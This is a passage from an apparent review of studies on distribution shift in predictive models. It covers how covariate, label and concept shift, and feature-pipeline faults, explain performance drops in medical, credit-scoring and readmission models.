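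*Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (2025) is the closest medical counterpart to the census study. Weighting for covariate shift recovered at most 15% of the lost performance and sometimes reduced performance further. In SUPPORT2, a dataset of seriously ill hospital patients, changing how the model used six features recovered the whole loss. The paper concludes that covariate or label shift alone cannot explain the drops. The six-feature result supports this, but the failure of weighting is weaker evidence because the paper suggests that the samples were too small for it, and small samples can make weighting fail even when only the inputs have changed.

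*External validation and updating of NTCP models for radiation pneumonitis* reports a simpler kind of change. The model predicts lung inflammation after radiotherapy. In 100 new patients, it ranked risks as well as before, with an AUC of 0.72 against 0.71, but its predictions were too high. The intercept correction was −1.04 on the log-odds scale, so a patient with a predicted risk of 50% would have had a risk of about 26%. Prior probability shift produces a constant change in log-odds, which lowering the intercept would correct. An unrecorded difference in treatment could produce the same pattern.

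A model can fail on new data even when nothing has shifted. *An Exploratory Six-Probe Blood RNA Signature for Predicting 12-Month Cognitive Decline* describes a model based on the activity of six genes. In 91 new participants, its predictions had a correlation of only 0.02 with the actual changes in test scores, and predicting the training average for everyone gave a smaller error. The researchers ruled out a shift in the inputs because the average for each gene differed by less than half a standard deviation between the two samples. Their figures support this, since differences of that size would reduce the effective sample size by only about a quarter if the genes were independent and normally distributed. They also ruled out a shift in the outcomes. The remaining explanations are a change in P(y|x) or a chance pattern in the training sample.

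Some audits define the change in P(y|x) as whatever other explanations don't account for. *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (2026) proposes this for credit scores that have become worse at separating borrowers who default from those who repay. A lender first tests whether a change in the mix of borrowers explains the decline, then whether covariate shift does, and attributes the rest to the model itself. The remainder would also include the effect of anything the lender doesn't record, such as a borrower's recent job loss.

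Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, point out that the same shift in recorded inputs can come from a different population or from a fault in the software that prepares the features. If a program starts to record monthly income as annual income, customers will look poorer even if their incomes haven't changed. Weighting the data would adjust for a poorer population, when the analyst should repair the program. In experiments on real datasets with simulated faults, separating the two sources generally gave better estimates of the model's current performance and of how much a repair would improve it.

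An average can also hide a model's failure for some people. Singh and colleagues describe a model that predicts hospital readmissions with 85% accuracy in one hospital and 83% in another. That small difference could come from a drop of 20 points among a tenth of the patients and no change among the rest. Their method therefore tests whether either kind of shift has caused an unacceptable drop in performance for any sufficiently large subgroup, then looks for variables that could explain it. A change in inputs may harm a different group than a change in P(y|x) does, so a hospital may need a different remedy for each.
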